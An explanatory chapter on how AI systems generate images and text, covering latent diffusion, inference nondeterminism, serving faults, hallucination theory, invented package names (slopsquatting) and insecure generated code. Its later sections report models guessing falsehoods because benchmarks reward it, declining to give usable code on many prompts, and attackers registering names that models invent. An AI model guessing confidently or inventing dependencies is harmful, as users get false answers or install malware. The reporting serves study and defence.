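Running a large network hundreds of times on every pixel takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* describes a method, latent diffusion, that avoids most of it by working on a compressed version of the picture. The method uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained beforehand. The encoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder expands the latent back into a picture. The diffusion model trains on latents instead of pixels. To generate a picture, the software fills a latent-sized grid with noise, removes the noise step by step, guided by the prompt, and runs the decoder once at the end.

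A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers. If the encoder shrinks each side eightfold and keeps four numbers per location, the latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. The compression discards fine detail, which the decoder replaces with something plausible. This hardly matters for grass or hair, but it matters more for small print, where a few misplaced pixels can turn one letter into another.

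### Flow matching

Many newer models use flow matching, which replaces the noise prediction with something simpler to write down. In the basic version that *Flow Matching Neural Processes* (2025) describes, time runs from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished picture, and the intermediate picture is a straight mix of the two:

x_t = t · x_1 + (1 − t) · x_0

Here x_0 is the noise and x_1 is the training picture, the reverse of the diffusion notation. The network learns to predict the velocity x_1 − x_0, the direction and speed from noise to picture, again with a squared loss. For a pixel with noise 1 and a true value of 0.5, the halfway value is 0.75 and the velocity is −0.5. If the network predicts −0.45 there and the software follows that velocity for the remaining half of the time, the pixel ends at 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.525.

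Each training example follows a straight line, but many lines from different pictures cross at the same point, and the network has no information about which one it is on. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* describes the network's target as the average velocity of everything passing through that point. This average changes along the way, so the path bends and the software usually has to follow it in several steps rather than one.

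Flow matching is closely related to diffusion. *Flow Matching in the Low-Noise Regime* (2025) describes both with one formula, a weighted mix of picture and noise, in which only the weights differ between the two methods. *Generative Predictive Control* (2025), a robotics paper, calls them equivalent under some technical conditions. Flow matching appeals in practice because it is simple. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) lists large applications in images, video, speech and protein design.

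### Pictures as tokens

A language model can also produce pictures if software represents them as tokens. An encoder might divide a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 square patches and replace each patch with the number of the closest entry in a codebook of 16,384 visual patterns. The picture becomes a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A transformer can generate such a sequence one token at a time, as it does with text, and a decoder then converts the tokens into pixels.

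This design lets text and pictures share one sequence, so the model can draw on the whole conversation, including uploaded pictures, without a separate text encoder. However, a reader can't interpret a picture token until the decoder has run. A system can also combine the methods, for instance by having a transformer produce tokens and a diffusion model turn them into pixels.

OpenAI adopted token prediction for a major product in March 2025. Its earlier DALL·E was a diffusion model, whereas OpenAI describes the new image generation in GPT-4o as "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), this lets the image generator use all of the model's knowledge and put text into pictures reliably. The launch page includes a sample picture of a whiteboard with a proposal to model text, pixels and sound with "one big autoregressive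 transformer". The proposal lists uneven data rates among the drawbacks and suggests modelling compressed representations instead of raw pixels. OpenAI presented the picture as a demonstration of lettering, so it is only a hint about the design.

### What developers disclose about current systems

OpenAI has since disclosed less. ChatGPT Images 2.0 took first place in every category of the Image Arena leaderboard within 12 hours of its release in April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported that the company called it a "generalist model" and "GPT for images" but declined to say what kind of architecture it uses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, covers two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. It lists broad categories of training data, such as public internet content, licensed material and data from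 users, but does not explain how the models turn a request into pixels.

Google's documents are hardly more informative. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers the model sold as Nano Banana Pro, says under "architecture" only that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes that model as a transformer that activates only some of its parameters for each token. Nano Banana Pro outputs an image with up to 64,000 tokens. This suggests that it predicts tokens but doesn't prove it, because a company can count tokens for billing however its model makes images. Google also says the model reasons about lighting, camera angle and depth of field before rendering, as The Decoder reported. The cheaper Nano Banana 2.1, which replaced February's Nano Banana 2, runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to Finance.ua's *Google выпустила новую модель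 генерации изображений Nano Banana 2.1*.

An outsider often can't tell whether a picture from a leading commercial system came from diffusion, token prediction or a mixture. A firm that builds on such a system has to check the pictures without knowing which mistakes the method tends to make.

### Why a picture is harder to check than structured text

Suppose the mail-order firm generates an advertisement for its lamp, which has three bulbs and costs 39.90. For a refund order in JSON, a parser or constrained decoding can enforce the format, and a database can confirm that the order exists. These methods don't work for the advertisement, because no grammar defines a correct picture of a lamp and no rule identifies the picture token that starts a fourth bulb.

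Ordinary software can check that a picture file opens and has the right dimensions. The dimensions are worth checking, since Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash image* lists better adherence to the requested aspect ratio among the model's improvements. Software can also read provenance marks. OpenAI adds signed metadata in the industry's C2PA format and Google DeepMind's invisible SynthID watermark. These marks help identify a picture as generated, but software can't use them to detect that the lamp has four bulbs or that the picture nearly copies one in the training data.

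The price in the advertisement is a pattern of dark pixels, so software has to read it with a text recognition model before comparing it with the database. That model can misread blurred digits, or output the correct spelling of a word that customers will see misspelt. Prohibited words drawn in the image also have to be read this way, because a filter that searches strings will miss them. Image models can draw quite a lot of text. When OpenAI tested Images 2.5 for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, it had the models write their reasoning and final answer inside a picture, and graded the answer from the picture.

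Checking earlier doesn't help much either. Halfway through diffusion, the estimate of the clean picture is still too blurred to show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8. If a model reasons first, a checker can read its plan, but a plan for three bulbs doesn't guarantee three bulbs in the picture. Such errors appear only in the finished picture, and they have persisted through several generations of models. In November 2025 Google DeepMind listed blurry small text, confusion of left and right, and people or characters who don't quite match the picture supplied. According to Finance.ua, the October 2026 documentation for Nano Banana 2.1 still lists misplaced objects and, at the standard resolution, sometimes blurred small text. Google says the model is better at lettering than its predecessors, and moved its Google Pics editor to it in November. Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1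 for sharper text*, adds that the model is less likely to make unrequested changes. Such changes are still possible, so a checker has to look at the parts of a picture that should have stayed the same.

So a person or a program has to check the result. Google DeepMind had people rate Gemini 3 Pro Image and published the results as Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players by their results against each other. For lettering, the model scored 1198, compared with 1150 for OpenAI's GPT-Image 1 and 997 for Google's own previous model. On the usual Elo scale, those leads mean winning about 57 per cent and 76 per cent of comparisons respectively. Such scores help a buyer choose between models, but they don't measure the share of posters with a spelling mistake, which the firm needs to know before it publishes advertisements without checking them.

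People are too slow to check every picture a busy service produces, so companies use models instead. OpenAI runs a second multimodal model that examines each finished picture and blocks it if it breaks the company's rules. In a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, the system would have shown the user a forbidden picture for 1.09 per cent of prompts to Sunburst and 1.64 per cent of prompts to Images 2.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, where few people write such prompts. The test also used automated labels to classify pictures as forbidden, and OpenAI concedes that these labels may contain errors. The second model is meant to enforce content rules, so it would not block a harmless advertisement with the wrong price.

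## Why the same request can give different output

If the customer with the broken lamp sends the same message twice, the mail-order firm's assistant may promise a refund "within five days" the first time and "within five working days" the second. This can happen because the software deliberately picks tokens at random, because the server rounds its arithmetic differently when it is busy, or because somebody changed or broke the serving software between the two messages. A developer can turn off random sampling with a single setting, but that does not prevent the rounding differences or the faults.

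### Random sampling

Most systems pick each token at random, weighted by its probability. In the earlier example with four possible tokens after "within five", two runs at temperature 1 pick the same token with probability 0.61² + 0.22² + 0.14² + 0.03², or about 0.44, so they differ at that step more often than not.

The random numbers come from a generator that produces the same series whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. If the operator fixes the seed and the probabilities stay the same, the text stays the same. The operator can also set the temperature to 0. The softmax formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at 0, and the software switches to greedy decoding. Either setting should make the output repeat exactly, but often it doesn't.

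### Rounding and batch size

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which came up only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, as far as Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which are correct.

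The cause is rounding. Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1000 + 4 = 1004, which rounds to 1000, and the same happens with the next two fours, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, 1000 + 4 still rounds to 1000, but 4 + 4 = 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010. The exact total is 1012. Floating-point addition is not associative, which means the grouping can change the result.

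A language model computes each logit from a very large number of such sums, and how the server groups the numbers in each sum depends on how much work it has. Servers save time by processing several requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a server handles a sum of four numbers. When a request is alone, the software splits its sum between two parts of the graphics processor, which each add one pair. With four requests in the batch, both parts have enough to do, so one of them adds all four numbers in order. In the example, the same sum would come to 1010 on a quiet server and 1000 on a busy one, though real differences are usually tiny.

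The same request can give different output because the server processes it in a batch with other requests, and a customer has no control over who else is using the service. The server's calculation is repeatable as long as the whole batch is the same. Thinking Machines Lab thinks the unpredictable timing of parallel calculations, a common explanation, is not the main cause, because multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also change the output. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds that the output also depends on how the server divides a long prompt into chunks and whether it reuses stored results from an earlier request.

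The effect of a tiny change in a logit depends on the token's probability. By the softmax formula, raising a token's logit by a small amount d raises its probability p by about p(1 − p)d. For d = 0.01, that is 0.0025 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0001 at p = 0.99. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the same pattern across several models and processors, with the largest variation at probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none near 0 or 1. Under greedy decoding, a tiny change affects which token is chosen only if the two leading tokens are nearly tied, but once a different token is in the context, everything after it can differ. Fixing the seed when sampling doesn't prevent this, because a slight shift in the boundary between two tokens can put the same random number on the other side.

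Different wording is often harmless, so Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, also counted changed answers. They gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems with greedy decoding at three levels of server load. With Qwen3-30B, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Qwen's share of correct answers stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent, so a developer who tracked only that share would see almost no change, even though the answer to one problem in 40 depended on server load.

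### The cost of repeatable output

Adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size solves the problem. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. Generation is slower, though, because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. Generating 1,000 short texts with a smaller model took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds with the fixed order, which fell to 42 seconds after an improvement to one component. The company had not put much effort into speed.

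SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models, now have deterministic modes based on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the one in SGLang. These modes can slow down a whole batch when only a few requests need repeatable output. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), throughput for a batch of 11 requests fell by 56 per cent when one of them needed it, because all 11 had to use the slower calculation. The paper's alternative is to generate text at full speed, recheck the tokens only for requests that need repeatable output, and redo any that don't match.

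Other work from 2026 keeps the fast calculations and controls the conditions in which they run. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then pad the batch with dummy entries so its size never changes. In their tests, throughput was 15 to 324 per cent higher than with fixing the order in every calculation. Xin and colleagues fix only the few settings through which the batch affects the choice of calculation. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM. But the operator has to tune it to the expected traffic. With settings tuned for a different kind of traffic, one model took up to 4.17 times as long as with the right ones.

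A deterministic mode also may not be fully deterministic. Qin and colleagues count a mode as deterministic only if the same prompt and the same starting state of the sampler give bit-for-bit identical logits, whatever else the server is doing. vLLM's mode met this standard in every test on Llama 3.1 8B. On Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations of the two programs' deterministic modes had mismatches, and one of vLLM's matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches. Xin and colleagues found both modes repeatable, but on two other models, so an operator can't assume that a result for one model applies to another. Qin and colleagues' own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, though it is slower than the standard modes. They also caution that a mismatch in the logits is not necessarily a bug for the intended use.

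Even a system that passes such tests gives repeatable output only in one setup. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover changes to the hardware, the number format or the versions of the calculation software. A firm that rents a model from a supplier doesn't decide when these change.

### Faults and silent changes in serving software

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made the answers of its Claude models worse in August and early September 2025. Two of the faults affected how the system chose tokens.

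On August 25, Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to some of its servers. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should hardly ever appear. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and generated code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The history of the other token fault goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. The approximate method used to find the top k tokens quickly sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the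 bug appeared depended on the batch size, the model configuration and even whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

The remaining fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. After a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Later messages from the same user tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

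Anthropic did not detect these faults through its benchmarks, safety evaluations or trial deployments to small groups. One reason, according to the company, is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray token may not change a benchmark score. The evaluations were also noisy, and each fault had different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults had appeared. The company has since added tests for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

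OpenAI found smaller faults in its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a bug in constrained decoding that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. The team also measured slightly worse performance on some older hardware and removed that hardware. A new feedback tool let engineers trace a reported conversation to the machine that produced it.

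Changes outside the model can have similar effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, lists three in Claude Code, its coding agent. In March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Later that month, a bug began deleting earlier reasoning at every turn in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. In April the company told the model to keep its text short, an instruction that passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3 per cent drop. The changes also affected firms that used Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, but not those that called the model directly. The first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

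### What a passing test is worth

Ordinary software that passes a test will normally pass it again, but a text generator that passes once may fail the same test on the next run. Suppose the mail-order firm's assistant states a false refund rule in 0.1 per cent of its replies. The probability that 100 independent tests all pass is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent, yet the firm should expect 1,000 false replies in every million.

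The firm would need about 3,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure. If it runs 100 tests without a failure, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 per cent, which could still mean up to about 30,000 false replies in a million.

These figures assume that the tests are independent and that they resemble real use. A hundred tests on a quiet server at night all run under nearly the same conditions, so a fault like Anthropic's top-k bug, which occurred only with certain batch sizes, might not appear in any of them. Tests under realistic load would be more likely to reveal it.

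To get more information from a small test, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives each test prompt a continuous risk score instead of a pass or fail, then uses the scores to estimate the risk over a much larger number of prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied this method to a set of toxic prompts, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score in deployment was too low for all eleven models. One possible cause of such errors is that the test set lacks a rare kind of input.

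Variation also makes incidents hard to investigate. If an engineer repeats the request that led to a wrong refund, the assistant will probably give a good answer. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the engineer would need 1,000 attempts on average to see the error again. A recorded seed may not help, because the other requests on the server at the time can also affect the output. The firm therefore can't reliably work out what the assistant said from the customers' messages alone, so it needs to store each reply and each order to the payment system as they occur, along with the model version and settings.

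### When variation helps

Variation helps when a firm wants ten different advertising slogans. It also makes retries useful. If a refund order is in the wrong format, running the model again may produce a valid one, whereas a fully repeatable system would return the same broken order.

Repeatable output can also be wrong. Qin and colleagues say that a system can meet their definition and still produce the wrong logits or tokens. If the assistant's most probable answer is a false refund rule, greedy decoding will give that answer to everyone who sends the same message. An engineer can reproduce such an error and check whether a correction works. But customers rarely use the same words, and a repeatable system can still answer two versions of one question differently. Attackers can also exploit a recurring error more easily, as they do with software package names that models repeatedly invent.

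## Plausible output that is wrong: invented names and insecure code

A model can produce output that looks right but is wrong. A parser that checks only form will accept a well-formed command even if the software it names doesn't exist, and a program that exposes customers' data may still run and pass every test its developers wrote.

### Why models state falsehoods fluently

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

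Their explanation links writing to a simpler task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones, drawn from the same source as the training text, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if one reads its probabilities as verdicts. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and as "error" otherwise. If m is the share of statements that the model misjudges in this way, then the share of false statements among those it generates satisfies

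err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the source.

Half the test consists of true statements and half of errors, so 2m is the share of true statements that the model rates too low plus the share of errors that it rates too high. Every error rated too high has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates these errors at least as often as they appear among the test's errors. The true statements rated too low make up some share of the source, and the model gives all low-rated statements together at least that much probability, minus δ. At most |V|/|E| of this probability falls on true statements, because there are at most |V| of them, each with probability at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors. Adding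 the two parts gives the bound 2m ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ.

Suppose the source always gives a person's birthday correctly, but the person doesn't appear in the training sample. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". A model with no information about the birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Because this is just below the threshold of 1/364, every date is classified as an error. Only the true date is misclassified, which makes m = 0.5. No statement is above the threshold, so δ = 0, and the bound is 1 − 2/364, or 0.9945. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 0.9973.

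A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which the bound allows because δ rises to 1. But the goal of the first phase of training is to match the source, and such a model does not do this. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of the highly rated statements up or down would reduce the training loss. Ordinary training therefore pushes δ towards zero, which leads to errors.

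How many errors to expect depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, and it sees the capital of France thousands of times. Birthdays follow no pattern, so for these the paper borrows an idea from Alan Turing, who estimated the probability of meeting something new from the share of observations that have occurred exactly once. If a share s of the N training examples are facts that appear only once, then with a probability of at least 99 per cent

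err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. Kalai and colleagues sum this up by saying that if 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, one should expect a model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. That is the figure for unlimited data. With a billion examples and δ = 0 the formula guarantees about 19 per cent, and with a million only about 8.

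The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be worded in only one way, that the right answers are random and unrelated to each other, and that users ask the same mix of questions as appears in the training data. Real data break all of these assumptions, mostly in ways that are expected, according to the paper, to add errors. The result also covers only models that have just finished the first phase of training, which is a more serious restriction. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, contrary to a popular claim. A program that answers from a fixed list and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", never hallucinates, although it would be too limited for most people to buy.

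Not all errors come from missing facts. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The tokenizer gives the model chunks such as "EEP" instead of individual letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1.

### Why later training does not remove the guesses

Later training could teach a model to abstain, and to some extent it does. In its public summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI claims that GPT-5 produces significantly fewer hallucinations but concedes that ChatGPT still produces them. Kalai and colleagues blame the way the field scores models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns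 nothing.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. It still scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy on models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. All four models gave fewer wrong answers this way, but also fewer right ones, so a company that adopted the remedy would rank lower on an accuracy leaderboard.

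One proposal is to print the scoring rule in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and no answer scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with an 80 per cent chance of being right gains 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70 per cent chance loses 0.2.

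This diagnosis is somewhat convenient for OpenAI, which three of the four researchers listed as their affiliation in 2025. A developer can reward a model for declining to answer in its own training, whatever public leaderboards reward, so the incentive argument explains why companies tolerate guessing better than it explains why they couldn't stop it.

Even if matching the source forces a model to make errors, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that giving up this match, called calibration, gains nothing unless the model also stops saying anything new. They use Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theory, in which very few of the plausible statements outside the training data are true and nothing in the data distinguishes these from the false ones. Suppose there are U such unseen statements, of which at most K are true. Each then has at most a K/U chance of being true.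 A model that puts a share v of its probability on unseen statements will put at least v(1 − K/U) on false ones on average, whether or not it is calibrated. They call v the innovation rate and prove related bounds that hold with high probability. More training data alone can't remove the errors as long as v stays above zero.

This generality has a drawback, because the assumption fails wherever there is a pattern to learn. For example, a model can correctly work out a sum it has never seen. The framework also treats a statement as true only if it appears in the source, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination.

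Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) add in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucination can come from biased inference as well as missing knowledge. If so, a model may have the relevant knowledge and still produce a more familiar but wrong answer, so supplying facts won't always help.

### From an invented name to installed malware

A software package is ready-made code that programmers reuse. Public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, host millions of packages, and a single command such as "pip install" followed by a name downloads one. Package names tend to follow conventions, so a model can assemble one that looks right, but the conventions don't determine whether anyone has published a package under that name.

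*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) describes code that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote when asked to set up a monitoring tool. The code loaded a real package, "@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node", and an invented one, "@opentelemetry/auto". Only the owner of the "@opentelemetry" prefix can publish under it, so this mistake only causes an error message. Most package names have no such protection. Anyone with an email address can register an unclaimed name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

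An attacker can therefore find out which names models invent and publish a malicious package under one of them. If a developer later asks a model for help, gets code that includes the name, and installs the package, the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine. The attacker never contacts the developer or tampers with the model. When an agent installs packages by itself, no person has the chance to question the name.

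This is called slopsquatting. According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word in April 2025 from "slop" and "typosquatting", the older trick of registering likely misspellings of popular package names.

### How often models invent packages

Spracklen and colleagues established the problem of invented package names by generating 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2 per cent of package references from commercial models and 21.7 per cent of those from open models were invented. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 per cent. Across all the models, the study found 205,474 different invented names.

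Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models. The fourth version of his paper, from November, covers 199,840 generations:

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Generations with an invented package | Refusals or no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
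| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last by one measure and first by the other because it returned no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts, and an empty answer contains no invented packages. Based on the middle column, a team that requests 1,000 pieces of code could expect between 21 and 34 of them to include at least one invented package.

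The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, is no longer an outlier, a real change since 2024, but the lowest rate of invented names has hardly moved. The comparison with 2024 is a little uncertain, because Churilov cleaned his data more thoroughly and nobody has applied the same corrections to the 2024 figures. Python code often loads a package under a different name from the one used to install it. Earlier versions of his paper counted some of these correct names as inventions and relied on outdated package lists. He then checked every name against the live registries, twice and by two methods, which lowered each model's rate by about a fifth from the earlier range of 4.62 to 6.10 per cent.

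Churilov is an independent researcher who worked alone and paid for most of the study himself, and some of his earlier numbers could not be reproduced even from his own stored data. To his credit, he lists every correction, but another team should repeat the count. He describes the models he tested as frontier models, but two of them are small and cheap, and he ran GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting to save money. He did not test agents that can look packages up. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the models may have trained on them, which would make the rates look better than they are.

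The rate of invented packages depends heavily on what people ask. In Churilov's data, it was 2.28 per cent for one set of questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and 5.44 per cent for one set of prompts written by a language model. Hillah and colleagues gave six models 189 tasks from a standard programming benchmark and found almost no invented packages once they allowed for the mismatched Python names. They consider slopsquatting a risk in rare cases rather than average ones. Developers who use only well-known libraries will seldom encounter it.

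### Names that every model invents

All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. An attacker who registers one of these names can reach users of models from four companies. Of the 104 names, 54 differ from a real package's name by one character.

Churilov suggests two reasons for the overlap. Companies train on much the same public text, including tutorials that refer to a package by an informal name. Models also extend naming conventions too far. The web framework Ember, for instance, has internal modules with names like "@ember/service", which look like packages one could install separately but are not. If he is right, a company can correct its own model's answers, but retraining that model won't remove the shared errors from the public text.

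Outsiders can register only some of the shared names. The security firm Socket judged that they could register 12 of the 18 npm names on the earlier list. PyPI's security team said its rules left 41 of the disclosed Python names open to registration, but it did not say which, and the list has since changed.

### How often somebody registers an invented name

Of 2,282 package names that did not exist when the models produced them, 25 had been registered by November, or about 1 per cent in six months. One package carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and one of those was labelled a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, which may not all be attacks, because researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers out.

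An accident let him test whether publishing the names attracts registrations. On April 30, 2026, a day after disclosing his list privately to PyPI and Socket, he mistakenly uploaded it to a public repository, where it stayed until November 7. In the main comparison, none of 87 exposed names had been registered, compared with 2 of 101 similar names he had never published. The 95 per cent interval rules out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but by his own calculation, groups this small could reliably reveal only a rise as large as 1 per cent to about 10.5 per cent. Few people may have seen the list, so the result does not establish that publishing such names is safe.

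More worryingly, at least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malicious packages before the experiment began. The models still suggested these names after the registries had removed the packages.

These figures show that models invent names and that people occasionally register them, but they do not measure how many developers have installed malware this way.

### Why an existence check is not enough

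Looking up each package before installing it catches invented names only while they are unregistered and harmless. A registry returns the code 404 for a name that doesn't exist and 200 for one that does, so once an attacker registers an invented name, the check passes. Defences applied during generation, such as PackMonitor, would share this weakness if they took their permitted names from the live registry.

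Hillah and colleagues therefore also examined a package's age, number of releases, author and description. On 100 prompts about obscure or invented libraries, these checks produced ten warnings that the existence check had not, all about two real packages. The system put the probability of a problem at only about 0.30. The researchers stress that both packages may be legitimate young projects, and most such projects are sparsely documented too.

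Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, report that such cases are common. They tested small models that run on personal computers and flagged 179 package names, counting repeats. Half of the names did not exist, and a classifier flagged the other half, which were on PyPI, because of suspicious metadata. They conclude that an existence check alone would have caught only half of the hallucinations.

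Their own list of flagged names suggests a less alarming reading. Of the 90 flags on existing packages, 36 are for "pil", the name Python code uses to import the popular image library Pillow, so a model that writes it in an import statement has made no mistake. The same is true of "faiss", "tabula", "haystack", "camelot" and "skimage", and together these six names account for 54 of the 90 flags. Many of those flags would not count as hallucinations under Churilov's rules. The names can still cause trouble if a developer, or an agent reacting to a "module not found" error, tries to install a package under its import name.

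The classifier also drew 82 per cent of its signal from two clues, the number of maintainers and the presence of a link to GitHub. An attacker who knows this can add a link. Raj and Sahu also tried passing failed requests to a larger model from the same family, but about 84 per cent failed again.

The same weakness affects any invented name that a stranger can claim. A model may output a nonexistent web address for a bank's login page or a code repository. If the domain or account name is free, somebody can register it, and a check that the address works will then succeed.

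### Code that works but is insecure

Generated code can also be dangerous when every package in it is real. Suppose a developer at the mail-order firm asks for a page that displays an order. The generated program reads the order number, 4821, from the web address, fetches that order and shows the lamp, the price and the delivery address. It passes every test, but it never checks that the order belongs to the logged-in user, so a visitor who changes 4821 to 4822 sees a stranger's address.

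Ordinary tests check that a program does what its users want. A security flaw is something else the program allows, and a developer who didn't think of it won't have written a test for it. If the reward in training depends only on passing such tests, the insecure order page gets the same reward as a secure one.

Hillah and colleagues describe an early test of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave it tasks chosen to elicit common security weaknesses, and about 40 per cent of the resulting programs were vulnerable. Hillah and colleagues also cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 participants, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one but believed it was more secure.

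BaxBench, a benchmark that Vero and colleagues published in 2025, measures separately whether model-written code works and whether it is secure. In each of its 392 tasks, a model writes the server side of a small web application. The researchers first run functional tests and then attack the programs with prepared exploits. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, produced correct programs in 62 per cent of cases. On average across the models, the exploits succeeded against about half of the correct programs. The true share of insecure programs could be higher, because those that survived may have flaws that the exploits did not target.

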